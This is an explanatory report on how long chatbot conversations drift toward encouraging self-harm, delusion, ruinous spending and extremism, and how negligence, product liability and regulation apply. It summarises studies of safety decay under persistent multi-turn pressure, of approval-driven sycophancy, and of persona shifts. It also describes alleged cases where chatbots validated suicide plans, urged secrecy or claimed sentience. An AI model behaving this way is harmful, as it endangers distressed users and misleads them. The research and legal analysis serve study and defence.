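# Gradual drift in chatbot conversations toward self-harm, financial loss and extremist content, and how the law treats it

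## What conversational drift is, and the legal ideas used to judge it

Conversational drift is a gradual change in a long chatbot conversation from acceptable replies to replies the chatbot would have refused to give at the start. A chatbot is a program, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, that answers messages using a large language model, a system trained on enormous amounts of writing to produce plausible continuations of text. Most long chatbot conversations are harmless. But according to lawsuits and news reports, some began with homework, a business idea or a question about politics and ended weeks later with replies that encouraged suicide, ruinous spending or violence.

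Courts and regulators have had to judge drift under rules that mostly predate chatbots. Lawyers usually look for a single act, statement or faulty item. A drifting conversation may contain no single reply that explains the harm, and no employee of the provider (the company that develops a chatbot or offers it to the public) wrote any of the replies.

### Turns, context, memory and safeguards

A turn is one user message and the chatbot's reply. Before each reply, the model takes in its context, which consists of its instructions, the conversation so far and any stored memories. The model retains nothing between replies, so the software around it feeds the conversation back in each time, or as much of it as fits. By turn 300, the context can include hundreds of the chatbot's own replies. If those replies had become more admiring or less careful by turn 50, every later reply builds on them.

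Stored memories let drift continue across separate conversations. The chatbot saves notes about a user, such as a job, a bereavement or a preference for blunt answers, and adds them to the context of later chats. In *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026), OpenAI described short factual summaries of earlier warning signs, which it stores separately from ordinary memory, keeps for a limited time and uses only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. Without these summaries, a conversation that continues an earlier dangerous one can look harmless.

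Safeguards are the training, filters and product features meant to stop harmful replies. Training makes a model more likely to refuse certain requests or to point a user to a helpline. Filters are separate programs that check messages and replies for dangerous content. Product features include break reminders during long sessions and the automatic transfer of sensitive conversations to a safer model. OpenAI announced both in *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025).

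A simple check for drift is to copy a late message into a new conversation with the same chatbot. If the chatbot refuses there but complied in the old conversation, the history probably made the difference. But the check can mislead when the meaning of the message depends on that history. A request for help with a farewell letter is unremarkable from someone changing jobs but alarming from someone who has spent a week describing despair. Without that history, a chatbot would help with the letter in the new conversation too. A fair comparison has to include the relevant facts with the request, to test how the chatbot replies when it receives them all at once.

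### How drift differs from other failures

If a chatbot gives a dangerous answer to someone's first question, the fault lies in that answer, and a tester can often find it by asking the question again. Drift depends on the earlier messages in a conversation, so testers who send only isolated messages will miss it.

Users also sometimes try to defeat the safeguards deliberately, which is known as jailbreaking. They claim that a forbidden request is for a novel, for example, or approach it through a planned series of innocent-looking questions. The transcript can look a lot like drift because it also moves by small steps, but the user's purpose is different. Someone caught up in drift is not trying to get past anything and may not notice that the replies have changed. In practice, the two are hard to tell apart. If a distressed teenager rewords a question after a refusal, the provider's lawyers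 can call it misuse, while the parents' lawyers can argue that anyone should expect a teenager to do this.

Other users have decided what to do before the first message and use the chatbot to look up information. Replies that help such a person may be dangerous, and the provider may be held responsible for them, but the conversation did not produce the plan. Not everyone fits clearly into one of these groups. For example, someone can arrive with years of suicidal thoughts but no plan, and the conversation may still move that person towards one.

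### Who uses chatbots, and for what

eSafety's *Talking to machines* (2026), from Australia's online safety regulator, distinguishes AI assistants from AI companions. Companies present assistants, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, as tools for tasks, information and learning, and companions, such as Character.AI and Anima AI, as sources of friendship and emotional support. A general-purpose chatbot is an assistant in this sense, and a companion chatbot is one designed or used for an ongoing personal relationship, although each statute draws the boundary differently. eSafety points out that the boundary is blurring because both kinds now offer memory, personalisation and human-like interaction, and teenagers in particular may form a relationship with either.

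British figures support this. *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026), published on 24 November, reports a survey by Ofcom, the UK's communications and online safety regulator, of 2,004 children aged 8 to 17 and their parents in August and September. Among the children who use the internet, 81% had used a chatbot in the previous six months. Of those users, 53% used chatbots for schoolwork and 9% for company or someone to talk to, according to Children of the Digital Age's *When Children Turn to AI Chatbots for More Than Homework* (2026). That 9% is roughly 7% of all the online children in the survey. Earlier in the year, Ofcom (2026) reported that 11% of 8-to-17s had used AI as someone to talk to or "as a friend", but the wording and the base were different, so the two figures are not evidence of a decline.

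*Teenagers now rely on AI chatbots for decisions* (bdnews24.com, 2026, title translated from Bengali), a news report on the November research, adds that 35% of the child users used chatbots daily and that just over a third of 13-to-17-year-olds had role-played with one. Of 2,081 adults in Great Britain, 64% had recently used a chatbot. About 12% reported talking to AI-generated characters, and 8% reported using chatbots for mental health purposes.

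Children with the least support elsewhere may be the ones who rely on chatbots most. In Internet Matters' *Me Myself AI* (2025), 35% of child users said that chatting with a chatbot feels like talking to a friend, rising to 50% among vulnerable children. One in eight said they talked to chatbots because they had no one else to speak with. *AI chatbots are becoming part of teenage mental health support* (Sandle, 2026) describes research in England on a narrower question, whether adolescents had turned to chatbots for mental health support. Nearly 3% had, and use was markedly higher among marginalised and vulnerable young people. Most of this use seemed to supplement conventional help rather than replace it.

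The main source of figures on users in acute distress is a provider's own estimate. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. It also estimated that 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.15% show potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, with some people in more than one group. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* applies these shares to more than 800 million weekly users, which gives about 1.2 million people with suicide indicators and 560,000 with signs of psychosis or mania. By February 2026 ChatGPT had over 900 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026). If the share had stayed the same, about 1.35 million of them would have shown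 suicide indicators. Neither that update nor the one of May 2026 gave a new share.

These estimates are uncertain, as OpenAI warned, because false alarms can make up a large share of what a detector flags when the thing it looks for is so rare. Suppose, hypothetically, that the true share is 0.10% of users, and that the detector catches 80% of them but wrongly flags 0.07% of everyone else. It would flag 0.08% of users correctly and 0.07% wrongly, so the uncorrected count would be 0.15%, which is 50% too high. If the detector missed more users than it wrongly flagged, the count would be too low.

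None of these figures measures drift. OpenAI's share is based on what users disclosed, regardless of how ChatGPT replied, and includes people who mentioned a plan in their first message. The Ofcom survey covered use and did not test whether use caused harm. The figures do show that even a rare failure in a product this size can affect a large number of people.

### Three example conversations

This report compares the law of different places by applying it to the same three invented conversations. In each, the user starts with no plan and does not try to get around the safeguards.

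In conversation A, a 16-year-old starts using a chatbot for homework and later writes about feeling hopeless. At first the chatbot refers the teenager to a helpline. Weeks later it validates a suicide plan and advises the teenager to keep it secret from the family. Who can sue, and for what, depends partly on whether the teenager dies, survives with injuries or gets help in time.

In Conversation B, an adult has an idea for an invention. Over 300 turns, the chatbot says the idea is worth millions, and each round of praise encourages the user to return with bigger claims. This is a delusional spiral, an exchange in which user and chatbot reinforce each other's false beliefs. The user leaves a job and spends 60,000 in savings (dollars, euros or pounds, depending on the court). Nobody is physically injured, and hardly any reply would break a rule on harmful content on its own.

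In conversation C, a lonely adult asks a chatbot about politics. Over several weeks, the replies become extremist and eventually include praise for an attack. The user later injures a stranger. The stranger has the clearest claim to compensation, but has never used the chatbot or agreed to its terms of service.

### Three legal routes

Negligence is the ordinary civil claim for harm caused by carelessness, and the claimant has to prove four things. The first is that the provider owed the claimant a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to avoid harming someone. The second is that the provider breached that duty by doing less than a reasonably careful provider would have done about risks it knew of or should have foreseen. The third is causation, meaning that the provider's conduct led to the harm. The fourth is damage of a kind the law compensates. Death and bodily injury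 qualify, but pure economic loss, meaning lost money that does not follow from an injury or damage to property, often does not. This is the main weakness of a claim over conversation B.

What a provider knew matters a good deal for breach, and OpenAI has acknowledged in *Helping people when they need it most* that its safeguards can become less reliable in long interactions. Causation is usually harder to prove. Courts generally start by asking whether the harm would have happened anyway. In conversation A, that depends on what the teenager would have done if the replies had kept recommending the helpline, which nobody can know for certain. In conversation C, the injury resulted from a crime committed after the replies, and judges often treat another person's deliberate act as breaking the causal link, though there are exceptions.

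Under strict product liability, the claimant must prove that a product was defective and that the defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Claims about drift will mostly allege a design defect, which is a fault in the product's design rather than in how one item was made. A claimant might argue that a chatbot should have ended or redirected a conversation long before its three-hundredth turn. A claim for failure to warn alleges that the maker did not tell users about a danger it knew or should have known about, which brings back part of the negligence inquiry. The claimant may first have to persuade the court that software, or the text it generates, is a product at all.

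Regulatory duties are obligations that legislation places on providers and a public body enforces, typically through orders and fines. A regulator can act before anyone is hurt, and it can usually act on a provider's poor systems without proving that they caused a particular death. But fines do not compensate victims, and the duties bind only the services that the legislation covers. Ofcom enforces the UK's Online Safety Act, and its *AI chatbots and online regulation* explains that the Act covers chatbots that are regulated services under its definitions or part of such a service. A chatbot that is neither can do the same harm without breaching the Act.

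### From allegation to finding

Much of the public record on harmful chatbot conversations comes from complaints, the documents that open lawsuits. A complaint contains one side's allegations and the chat excerpts that side chose to include. When the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI, their description of his conversations with ChatGPT was an allegation of this kind.

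Suppose the parents in conversation A also sue. The provider will probably ask the judge to dismiss the case early. At that stage, a US judge assumes the alleged facts are true and asks whether the law would then offer a remedy. If the judge lets the case proceed, the parents have won a legal argument but still have to prove what happened. The two sides may then agree to settle, often for an undisclosed sum and without any admission of fault, which leaves the legal question open for the next family. Only a finding of liability, made by a judge or jury after weighing the evidence from both sides, establishes that the provider was legally responsible, and a higher court may still overturn it.

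OpenAI has urged the public to reserve judgment on the lawsuits over ChatGPT and mental health, saying that initial filings often leave out relevant circumstances. As the defendant, OpenAI has an interest in that view, but the point is fair, and it applies equally to a company's own account of a conversation before a court has tested it. In February 2026, the company reported that a California court had coordinated a number of these cases into a single proceeding. Coordination puts related cases before one judge for efficiency and does not indicate which side is right.

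Companies also make admissions outside court, in blog posts and safety reports. A general admission that safeguards weaken in long conversations is useful evidence of what the provider knew and when. The claimant still has to prove that the safeguards weakened in the conversation at issue, and that this caused the harm.

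## Why safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer

In August 2025 OpenAI said that ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when someone first mentions suicidal intent, but after many messages over a long period it might give an answer that goes against its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as the conversation grows, which doesn't identify the cause. Researchers have since tested several possible causes, some much more thoroughly than others, and more than one can operate in the same conversation.

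### Earlier replies become a pattern to continue

A language model writes by continuing the text in its context. Suppose the user in conversation B asks at turn 5 whether the invention could make money, and the chatbot answers that it has real promise. At turn 6 that answer is part of the context, and a slightly warmer reply would fit it better than a cautious one. After a hundred such turns, the most plausible continuation is more praise.

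Safety training works against this, but Salmani and Lewis (2026) note in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* that developers mostly train on short examples of harmful requests, with feedback on isolated replies. A model can therefore learn to refuse a harmful request at turn 1 without learning much about refusing one at turn 100.

The researchers measured the decline by having two copies of the same model talk to each other. One copy played the assistant and the other played a user who never gives up on a harmful goal. They tested three open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The simulated user sought either specialised medical advice that should come from a clinician or dangerous information about building weapons. It relied on persistence alone, without coded text or other known tricks for defeating safeguards. A separate program, Llama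 Guard 4, labelled each reply safe or unsafe.

Salmani and Lewis counted depth in single messages after the opening request, so depth 11 is the assistant's sixth reply and depth 101 is its fifty-first. For short conversations, they had each side write two alternative messages at every step and followed every branch, which produced 2,048 complete conversations by depth 11. They repeated this with ten random seeds (starting values that change the model's random choices). The number of branches doubles with each message, so they could not follow every branch to depth 101. Instead, they sampled 50 conversations for each of 50 seeds, or 2,500 for each model and goal. The table gives the percentage of replies that Llama Guard labelled safe.

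| Model | Goal | First reply | Depth 11 | Depth 101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | Medical advice | 90 | 46 | 28 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Weapons | 100 | 55 | 38 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Medical advice | 100 | 43 | 22 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Weapons | 100 | 61 | 44 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Medical advice | 85 | 38 | 15 |
| Gemma-4-26B | Weapons | 100 | 52 | 36 |

Most of the decline came early in the conversation. Gemma's rate on medical advice dropped 47 percentage points over the first six replies and another 23 over the next 45.

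One possible explanation is that the simulated user got better at asking. To test this, Salmani and Lewis also ran Llama Guard on the user's messages. Beyond a depth of about 30 to 40, it labelled roughly half or more of them safe for much of the remaining conversation, yet the assistant's replies kept getting worse. This fits the idea that a model's own concessions lead to further concessions. But the user may still be pursuing the harmful goal indirectly in messages that Llama Guard labels safe. The conversation's length, the user's accumulated messages and the assistant's earlier replies also grow together, so the experiment cannot separate their effects. For these reasons, Salmani and Lewis caution against treating accumulated context as the only cause.

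*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) came closer to separating these factors and used real conversations. The researchers took 589 passages, averaging about 19 messages each, from the chat logs of 18 people who reported psychological harm. They then had other models reply to each of the user's messages but left those replies out of the history, so every model responded to the same conversation.

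The next test added more of the original conversation before the passages. With 350 extra messages, chatbots failed to discourage self-harm in 41.1% of cases where the user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30.0%. Passages near the start of a conversation were excluded because they lacked 350 earlier messages to add, so part of the increase could reflect which passages remained.

They also fitted a statistical model that controlled for how often the original chatbot had already shown the behaviour in question. Each additional 100 messages was still associated with about 6 percentage points more talk of a personal relationship with the user, about 4 points more delusional content and about 4 points less discouragement of harm. They found no clear effect on sycophancy or on active help with harm. Copying earlier lapses is therefore not the whole explanation. Salmani and Lewis mention another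 possible factor, which is that models use information unevenly across a long context.

Safeguards can also weaken in short conversations. *TAF-MED* (2026) covers 4,000 three-turn conversations in which users said they meant to treat themselves. Unsafe medical guidance appeared in 26.4% of first replies. The rate rose to 63.0% after a single follow-up, then fell to 53.1% in third replies as some conversations returned to safe guidance. Of the 2,915 conversations with a safe first reply, 61.4% later produced an unsafe one. Grok 4.3 had the lowest rate, at 24.4%, and Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest, at 96.2%. A failure at turn 300 may therefore come from a weakness that a tester could have found at turn 2.

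### Training on user approval produces sycophancy

The next cause is how companies train chatbots. In one stage, the developer gives the model a prompt, scores its replies, and adjusts the model to make higher-scoring replies more likely. The score combines several signals, such as whether the reply is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. People often like replies that agree with them, so if approval counts for enough of the score, the model becomes more agreeable in every conversation, including those where the user is wrong or unwell.

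OpenAI had a public failure of this kind after it released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. By Sunday 27 April the company could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

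In its early assessment, OpenAI believed that several changes had together weakened the main signal that held sycophancy in check. One was a new training signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This is the company's account of its own mistake, and outsiders cannot check how much each change contributed.

OpenAI's tests missed the problem. The standard evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and decided to launch. The user trial repeated the training's flaw of treating approval as a sign of quality, so a model that had become too agreeable could be expected to do well in it.

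Going back to the earlier version did not make GPT-4o safe in this respect. When Moore and colleagues reran GPT-4o on their passages, it showed delusional behaviours, such as endorsing a false belief or claiming to be sentient, in 50.3% of scored replies. They had picked those passages because the original conversations went badly, so the figure does not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI later said that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency.

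Feedback on other chatbots shows the same preference. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study by academic researchers and Anthropic, the company that makes the chatbot Claude, includes an analysis of more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations that could distort their picture of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a delusional belief. This held even when the user seemed to have adopted the false belief. Approval fell well below average when users had sent messages that Claude wrote for them or otherwise acted on its advice, often with regret. People notice when a message is badly received, but they have no reason to complain about a false theory they have come to believe.

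Ordinary training does not necessarily push models towards such replies. Sharma and colleagues tested one of Anthropic's preference models, a program that scores replies during training as a stand-in for human judgement. They wrote 360 prompts that invited harmful deference, generated 32 replies to each and used the preference model to choose among them. Stronger selection barely changed the rate of harmful replies, which suggests that the training signal neither strongly rewarded the behaviour nor corrected it.

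Sycophancy becomes drift when the user builds on each reply; otherwise the flattery would stay at a steady level. In conversation B, the user's claims get bigger, and the chatbot moves further from the truth by agreeing with each one. Sharma and colleagues found this pattern when they grouped 7,200 Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for distorting reality. In most groups, the distortion grew as the conversation went on. Typically, the user asked for confirmation, Claude gave it, and the user added to the belief. Where users mainly asked Claude for moral verdicts or decisions, the problem usually stayed at about the same level.

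### A role takes over from the assistant

A model learns to imitate the many kinds of characters in its training text before a company trains it to behave as an assistant. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) examines whether long conversations can move a model from the assistant character towards another one.

The researchers had three open-weight models (Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B) play 275 roles each, from consultant to ghost. They recorded each model's activations, the internal numbers it computes while writing, and subtracted the average for these roles from the average for the normal assistant. The result is a direction in the model's internal space, which they call the Assistant Axis. A reply's position along it shows how assistant-like the model is when writing that reply.

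Lu and colleagues then simulated 100 conversations of up to 15 turns on each of four subjects, with other AI models playing the users. The three models stayed close to the assistant end when the subject was coding or writing help, but all moved well away from it in conversations that resembled therapy and in philosophical discussions about AI. Vulnerable disclosures or demands that the model describe its inner experience were enough to cause this shift, even though no user was trying to get around the safeguards.

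Lu and colleagues gave Qwen a role in one turn and asked a harmful question in the next. The further the first reply was from the assistant character, the more often the model answered the harmful question, though the correlation was only moderate (0.39 to 0.52). The role itself also mattered, as Qwen gave more harmful answers as a demon than as an angel, even though the two roles are about equally far from the assistant character.

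A correlation doesn't show whether the change of character causes the harm, so the researchers tested this by limiting how far the character could change. Whenever a reply's position on the axis v fell below a floor τ, their software added back the shortfall, changing the activations h to h − min(h·v − τ, 0)v. On prompts designed to draw out a harmful persona, this cut harmful replies by nearly 60% without lowering scores on tests of general ability.

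They also replayed conversations with the same user messages. In one original conversation, Llama had endorsed a simulated user's wish to leave the world behind. In the replay, with the floor in place, it responded to the messages as signs of serious distress. Because only the intervention differed, the replays are good evidence that the change of character contributes to harm. However, there were only a handful of cases, the users were simulated, and the models were less capable than the leading commercial ones.

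The cause of the change in character is less clear. The user's latest message predicted 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far the reply moved from the previous one. A model's character therefore mostly follows what the user has just written. Practical questions can bring the model back to its assistant character, as they did in one conversation where Qwen had been playing a criminal information broker. These results are hard to reconcile with Salmani and Lewis, who found that assistants kept getting worse as the user's messages became milder. The two studies measured different things, and the user's latest message depends on everything said before it. Still, their disagreement is a reason not to assume that drift goes only one way.

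Chatbots take on the same kind of role in real conversations. In *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs*, Moore, Anthis and colleagues (2026) analysed 391,562 messages in the chat logs of 19 users who had experienced delusions and reported harm. They defined 28 behaviours, had a language model label every message, and checked a sample of 560 by hand. The chatbots described themselves as sentient in 21.2% of their messages. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 7.4 times as likely to express it within the next three messages and 3.9 times as likely to claim or imply sentience.

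Conversations in which the chatbot took on these roles also tended to be longer. After a message from either side expressing romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot claimed to be sentient, it was more than 50% longer. The logs cannot show whether romance keeps people talking or people who already want to keep talking turn to romance. In either case, the conversations most likely to become very long are also those in which the chatbot has moved furthest from the assistant role.

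### Memory carries a harmful theme into new chats

In the same logs, half of the 4,761 conversations had no more than about 14 messages, although some users exchanged tens of thousands over a few months. Much of what happened to these people therefore continued across many separate chats, even though starting a new chat removes the old messages from the context and so ought to stop all of this.

Stored memories are one way this can happen. Suppose the chatbot in conversation B saves a note that the user is developing a revolutionary engine. In the next chat, the chatbot can treat the engine as an established fact from its first reply, although it would have questioned the same claim from a stranger. The note may leave out that the user has stopped sleeping or resigned from a job.

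The evidence that memory contributes is thinner than the evidence for the other causes. In its account of the GPT-4o update, OpenAI said that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but that it had no evidence of a broad effect. None of the experiments on drift compared the same conversations with memory on and off.

Users also carry themes from one conversation to the next by hand. One participant in Moore and colleagues' chat-log study asked the chatbot for a ritual message meant to preserve its personality despite the safeguards, then pasted it into new conversations and kept refining it. Others invented rituals and coded messages to check that they were still talking to "their" chatbot. Sharma and colleagues describe Claude users who kept "memory files" for a romantic partner, with names, anniversaries and a shared history. These users could rebuild the relationship at the start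 of each chat even if the provider switched off its memory feature.

OpenAI uses summaries of earlier warning signs in the same way, to make ChatGPT more cautious in new chats. In May 2026 it reported results for GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, on simulated high-risk cases spread over several conversations. Safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. OpenAI did not give the starting rates, so it is unclear how often the model still responded unsafely. An improvement of 39% could mean a rise from 20% to about 28% or from 70% to about 97%.

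### Filters that score single messages miss a slow change

A typical filter takes one message or reply, estimates how dangerous it is, and blocks it if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and the estimates for the chatbot's replies in a conversation rise from 0.1 to 0.6 over 300 turns. The filter blocks none of them, although the last reply is far from anything the chatbot would have written at the start. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would catch the late replies, but it would also block many harmless ones in other conversations.

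A classifier, the program that scores content, can also underestimate how severe the content is. In August 2025 OpenAI said this was usually why content had got past its blocks. A filter can miss danger if it checks only the user's messages. In the experiment by Salmani and Lewis, Llama Guard labelled more of the user's messages safe as the assistant's replies got worse, so such a filter would have raised fewer alarms as the danger increased.

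A model still makes some errors when it reads more of the conversation. In the chat-log study by Moore and colleagues, the labelling model received each message with the three before it, and the researchers had revised its instructions several times. It flagged 81 messages as suicidal and 133 as expressing violent thoughts. Two researchers read them all and confirmed 69 of the suicidal labels and 82 of the violence labels, so nearly four in ten of the violence labels were false alarms. The team also had trouble getting the model to distinguish role-play from sincere statements.

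Single-message scores can still be useful if they do more than trigger a block. In *AI Psychosis*, Shimgekar, Gunda and colleagues (2026) built simulated users from real people's Reddit posts. One group was based on 1,166 people who posted often in communities about experiences such as paranoia and hallucinations, and the other on people with similar writing habits who did not post about mental health. A small language model played each user by imitating the style of five of that person's old posts in 34-turn conversations with GPT-5, a Llama model and a Qwen model.

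The researchers trained a classifier to rate, from 0 to 1, how closely a text resembles delusion-related writing. This DelusionScore rose by about 0.02 per turn with all three chatbots in the vulnerable group and fell by a little over 0.01 per turn in the comparison group.

They then made one change, giving the chatbots the score of the user's latest message before each reply. The trend in the vulnerable group reversed to a fall of 0.017 to 0.019 per turn, as the chatbots stopped elaborating on the user's beliefs and became more cautious. The score covered only one message and was not used to block anything. This suggests that many filters are weak partly because a score below the blocking threshold normally has no effect on the reply. But these simulated users expressed odd beliefs openly from the start. A method like this might help much less in conversation B, where the early messages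 would read like ordinary business plans.

### Do these results apply to distressed people?

The most dramatic figures come from the least realistic conversations. The user in Salmani and Lewis's experiment wants something forbidden from the first message and keeps pursuing it, whereas the teenager in conversation A begins with homework and has no such goal. The fall to between 15% and 44% safe replies therefore doesn't measure how often a distressed person will receive a dangerous answer, but it does show that a model can fail badly after a safe start. Salmani and Lewis also used only two harmful requests and one automatic judge, and they present their work as a proof of concept.

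Simulated vulnerable users are closer to the cases that matter, but a language model wrote both sides of the conversation. If the model playing a paranoid user tends to become more paranoid the longer it writes, the DelusionScore will rise whatever the chatbot does. The reversal under the intervention shows that the chatbot's replies influence at least a simulated user. Unlike simulated users, real people sleep, get bored, talk to friends and sometimes doubt what they have read. Shimgekar and colleagues describe their conversations as stress tests and make no clinical claims. The score may also partly reflect a change of topic, since its classifier was trained on posts from different Reddit communities.

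In other simulations, safety did not always decline. *Lost in Delusion* (2026) found that proprietary models intervened earlier when a distressed user also had delusions. Across all the models, a delusion raised the odds of a safety intervention by a factor of 1.62 when distress was mild. Two smaller open models, OLMo-3-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, hardly ever intervened once delusions were present. When the open models offered sympathy to a deluded user, 73% to 81% of those replies also confirmed the delusion or enabled harm, compared with 28% to 38% for users who were only distressed. The choice of model seems to matter more than any general effect of conversation length.

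Real logs avoid the problems of simulation, but the way researchers obtain them can skew the sample. The logs in the chat-log study came from 19 people who believed chatbots had harmed them, or from their families, and many of the 19 belonged to a support group. The study has no comparison group of people who had equally long conversations and came to no harm. It can show what happened in bad cases but not how common they are. *DelusionEval* draws on the same collection of logs, so the two studies are not independent evidence.

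After the 69 suicidal messages, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or referred the user to help 56.4% of the time, and it encouraged or facilitated self-harm 9.9% of the time. After the 82 messages about violence, it discouraged violence only 16.7% of the time. The paper gives two inconsistent figures for how often it encouraged violence, 17% and 33.3%. These percentages combine early and late messages, so they do not by themselves show that the replies got worse over time.

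The best evidence of how common the problem is comes from Sharma and colleagues' analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They found severe potential for distorting the user's sense of reality in 0.076% of the conversations, or about 1 in 1,300, and signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief in 0.048%. Both figures are limited because the researchers studied each conversation separately, so they would have missed a spiral spread over fifty short chats, and because many Claude users are programmers, whose conversations rarely carry this risk.

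The evidence that safeguards weaken as a conversation grows longer is fairly strong. The test that added real history to real passages found more harmful behaviour with a longer context, without using a simulated or determined user. The size of the effect in ordinary use remains unknown. Estimating it would require long conversations from a random sample of users, which only the providers have, and information about what happened to those users afterwards.

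### How the newest models score

OpenAI's own figures improved quickly after the GPT-4o episode. In October 2025 OpenAI said that an update had cut responses that fell short of its standards in sensitive conversations by 65% to 80%. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported the company's claim that the new model was more than 95% reliable even in longer, challenging conversations. In May 2026 OpenAI announced a further 50% improvement for suicide and self-harm in long single conversations, and a 16% improvement for harm to others. A rate above 95% cannot rise by half, so the second test must have been harder or measured something else. OpenAI wrote the tests and chose the standard in both cases.

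Outside tests also show progress, though it varies between companies. On the passages in *DelusionEval*, GPT-5.4 showed delusional behaviours in 15.6% of scored replies, down from about 50% for GPT-4o. It discouraged harm in 63.2% of relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original conversations, and helped with harm less than 1% of the time. Gemini 2.5 Pro showed delusional behaviours in 64.1% of replies. A version of Grok 4.20 without extended reasoning expressed or encouraged a personal relationship in 53.4% and helped with harm in 11.6%.

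Larger models were not reliably better. Claude Opus 4.7 engaged in relationship talk twice as often as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, and extra reasoning time made little difference to GPT-5.4. Although GPT-5.4 did well on average, Moore and colleagues found that its delusional behaviour still increased when they gave it more of the earlier conversation.

*EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark first released in May and later updated, includes models from September 2026. It tests whether chatbots follow rules against encouraging unhealthy attachment. For example, they should not claim human experiences, flatter users without being asked, or present themselves as a replacement for human relationships. The researchers searched a public collection of real ChatGPT conversations and found 229 in which the first reply broke none of the rules but a later one did. They then had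 16 models write their own replies at each turn. They kept this set of conversations private so that developers could not train on it.

Grok-4.7 did best in the longer conversations, breaking 20.1% of the rules checked, followed by GPT-6-Astra at 24.0%. On the benchmark's separate set of opening messages, their rates were 13.8% and 19.2%. All 15 models that took both tests broke at least one rule in a larger share of the conversations than of the opening messages. Part of that increase occurs because a conversation gives a model several chances to break each rule. But some models worsened more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 ranked fifth on opening messages and eleventh in the longer conversations, mainly because it used more human-sounding speech and flattery. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 ranked fourth on opening messages and fifth in the longer conversations.

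The Grok results show that a company can change this behaviour quickly. Grok-3 had the highest violation rate on opening messages of all 26 models tested, at 67.3%, and Grok-4.7, which came 19 months later, had the lowest. General ability does not explain the difference, since GPT-6-Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 score higher than Grok-4.7 on a broad capability index. But the 229 conversations last at most five turns, and the rules concern attachment and honesty about being an AI, not suicide or violence. A model that does well on this test could still fail the teenager in conversation A after several weeks.

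## Cases that ended in self-harm

The families of Adam Raine, Sewell Setzer III, Zane Shamblin, Mathias Habib and a Belgian man whom the press calls Pierre believe a chatbot contributed to their relative's suicide. These cases are among the closest real ones to conversation A. No court has decided the facts of any of them, and suicide rarely has a single cause. Anyone having suicidal thoughts can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland.

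### Two early cases on companion apps

The Belgian newspaper *La Libre* reported Pierre's death in March 2023. Pierre, a health researcher in his thirties with two children, had become extremely anxious about climate change. His widow told the newspaper that he spent about six weeks discussing his fears with Eliza, a character on the companion app Chai, and that Eliza became his confidante. In messages the newspaper quoted, the chatbot told him that he loved it more than his wife. When he raised suicide, it did not try to talk him out of it.

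His widow believed that he would still be alive without these conversations, though he was already very anxious when he began them. Chai's co-founder William Beauchamp told the news site Vice that after hearing of the death, the company had worked on a feature that shows supportive text when a user discusses something unsafe. Vice's reporters tried the app and still got harmful answers about suicide with little prompting.

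Sewell Setzer III used Character.AI, where people talk to chatbot characters, many of them created by other users. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company in federal court in Florida in October 2024. According to her complaint, he started using the service in April 2023, around the time he turned 14, and had become noticeably withdrawn within about two months. He spent the following months in romantic and sexual role-play, mostly with a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character, and died in February 2024.

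The New York Times published an exchange in which Sewell mentioned suicidal thoughts and the chatbot, staying in character, told him not to talk that way. Garcia alleges that in another exchange it asked whether he had a plan and then failed to discourage him. Character.AI offered its condolences and said it had introduced a pop-up that directs users to a helpline, but The New York Times reported that the pop-up was not active when Sewell died. In court the company argued that the First Amendment protected the chatbot's output, but the judge rejected this and allowed most of the claims to proceed, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025).

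### Adam Raine

Adam Raine's case has the most detailed public timeline, because his parents found his chat logs after his death and their lawyers based the lawsuit on them. Everything in the table comes from Edelson PC's *First Amended Complaint*, so all of it is allegation, including the descriptions of ChatGPT's replies.

| When | What Adam wrote about | How ChatGPT replied |
|---|---|---|
| September to October 2024 | Homework, universities, driving rules | Gave ordinary help and praised his curiosity |
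| Late autumn 2024 | Loneliness, and feeling nothing after two bereavements | Explained emotional numbness and offered to talk more, without suggesting a professional |
| December 2024 | Suicidal thoughts when anxious | Reassured him that such thoughts are common among anxious people |
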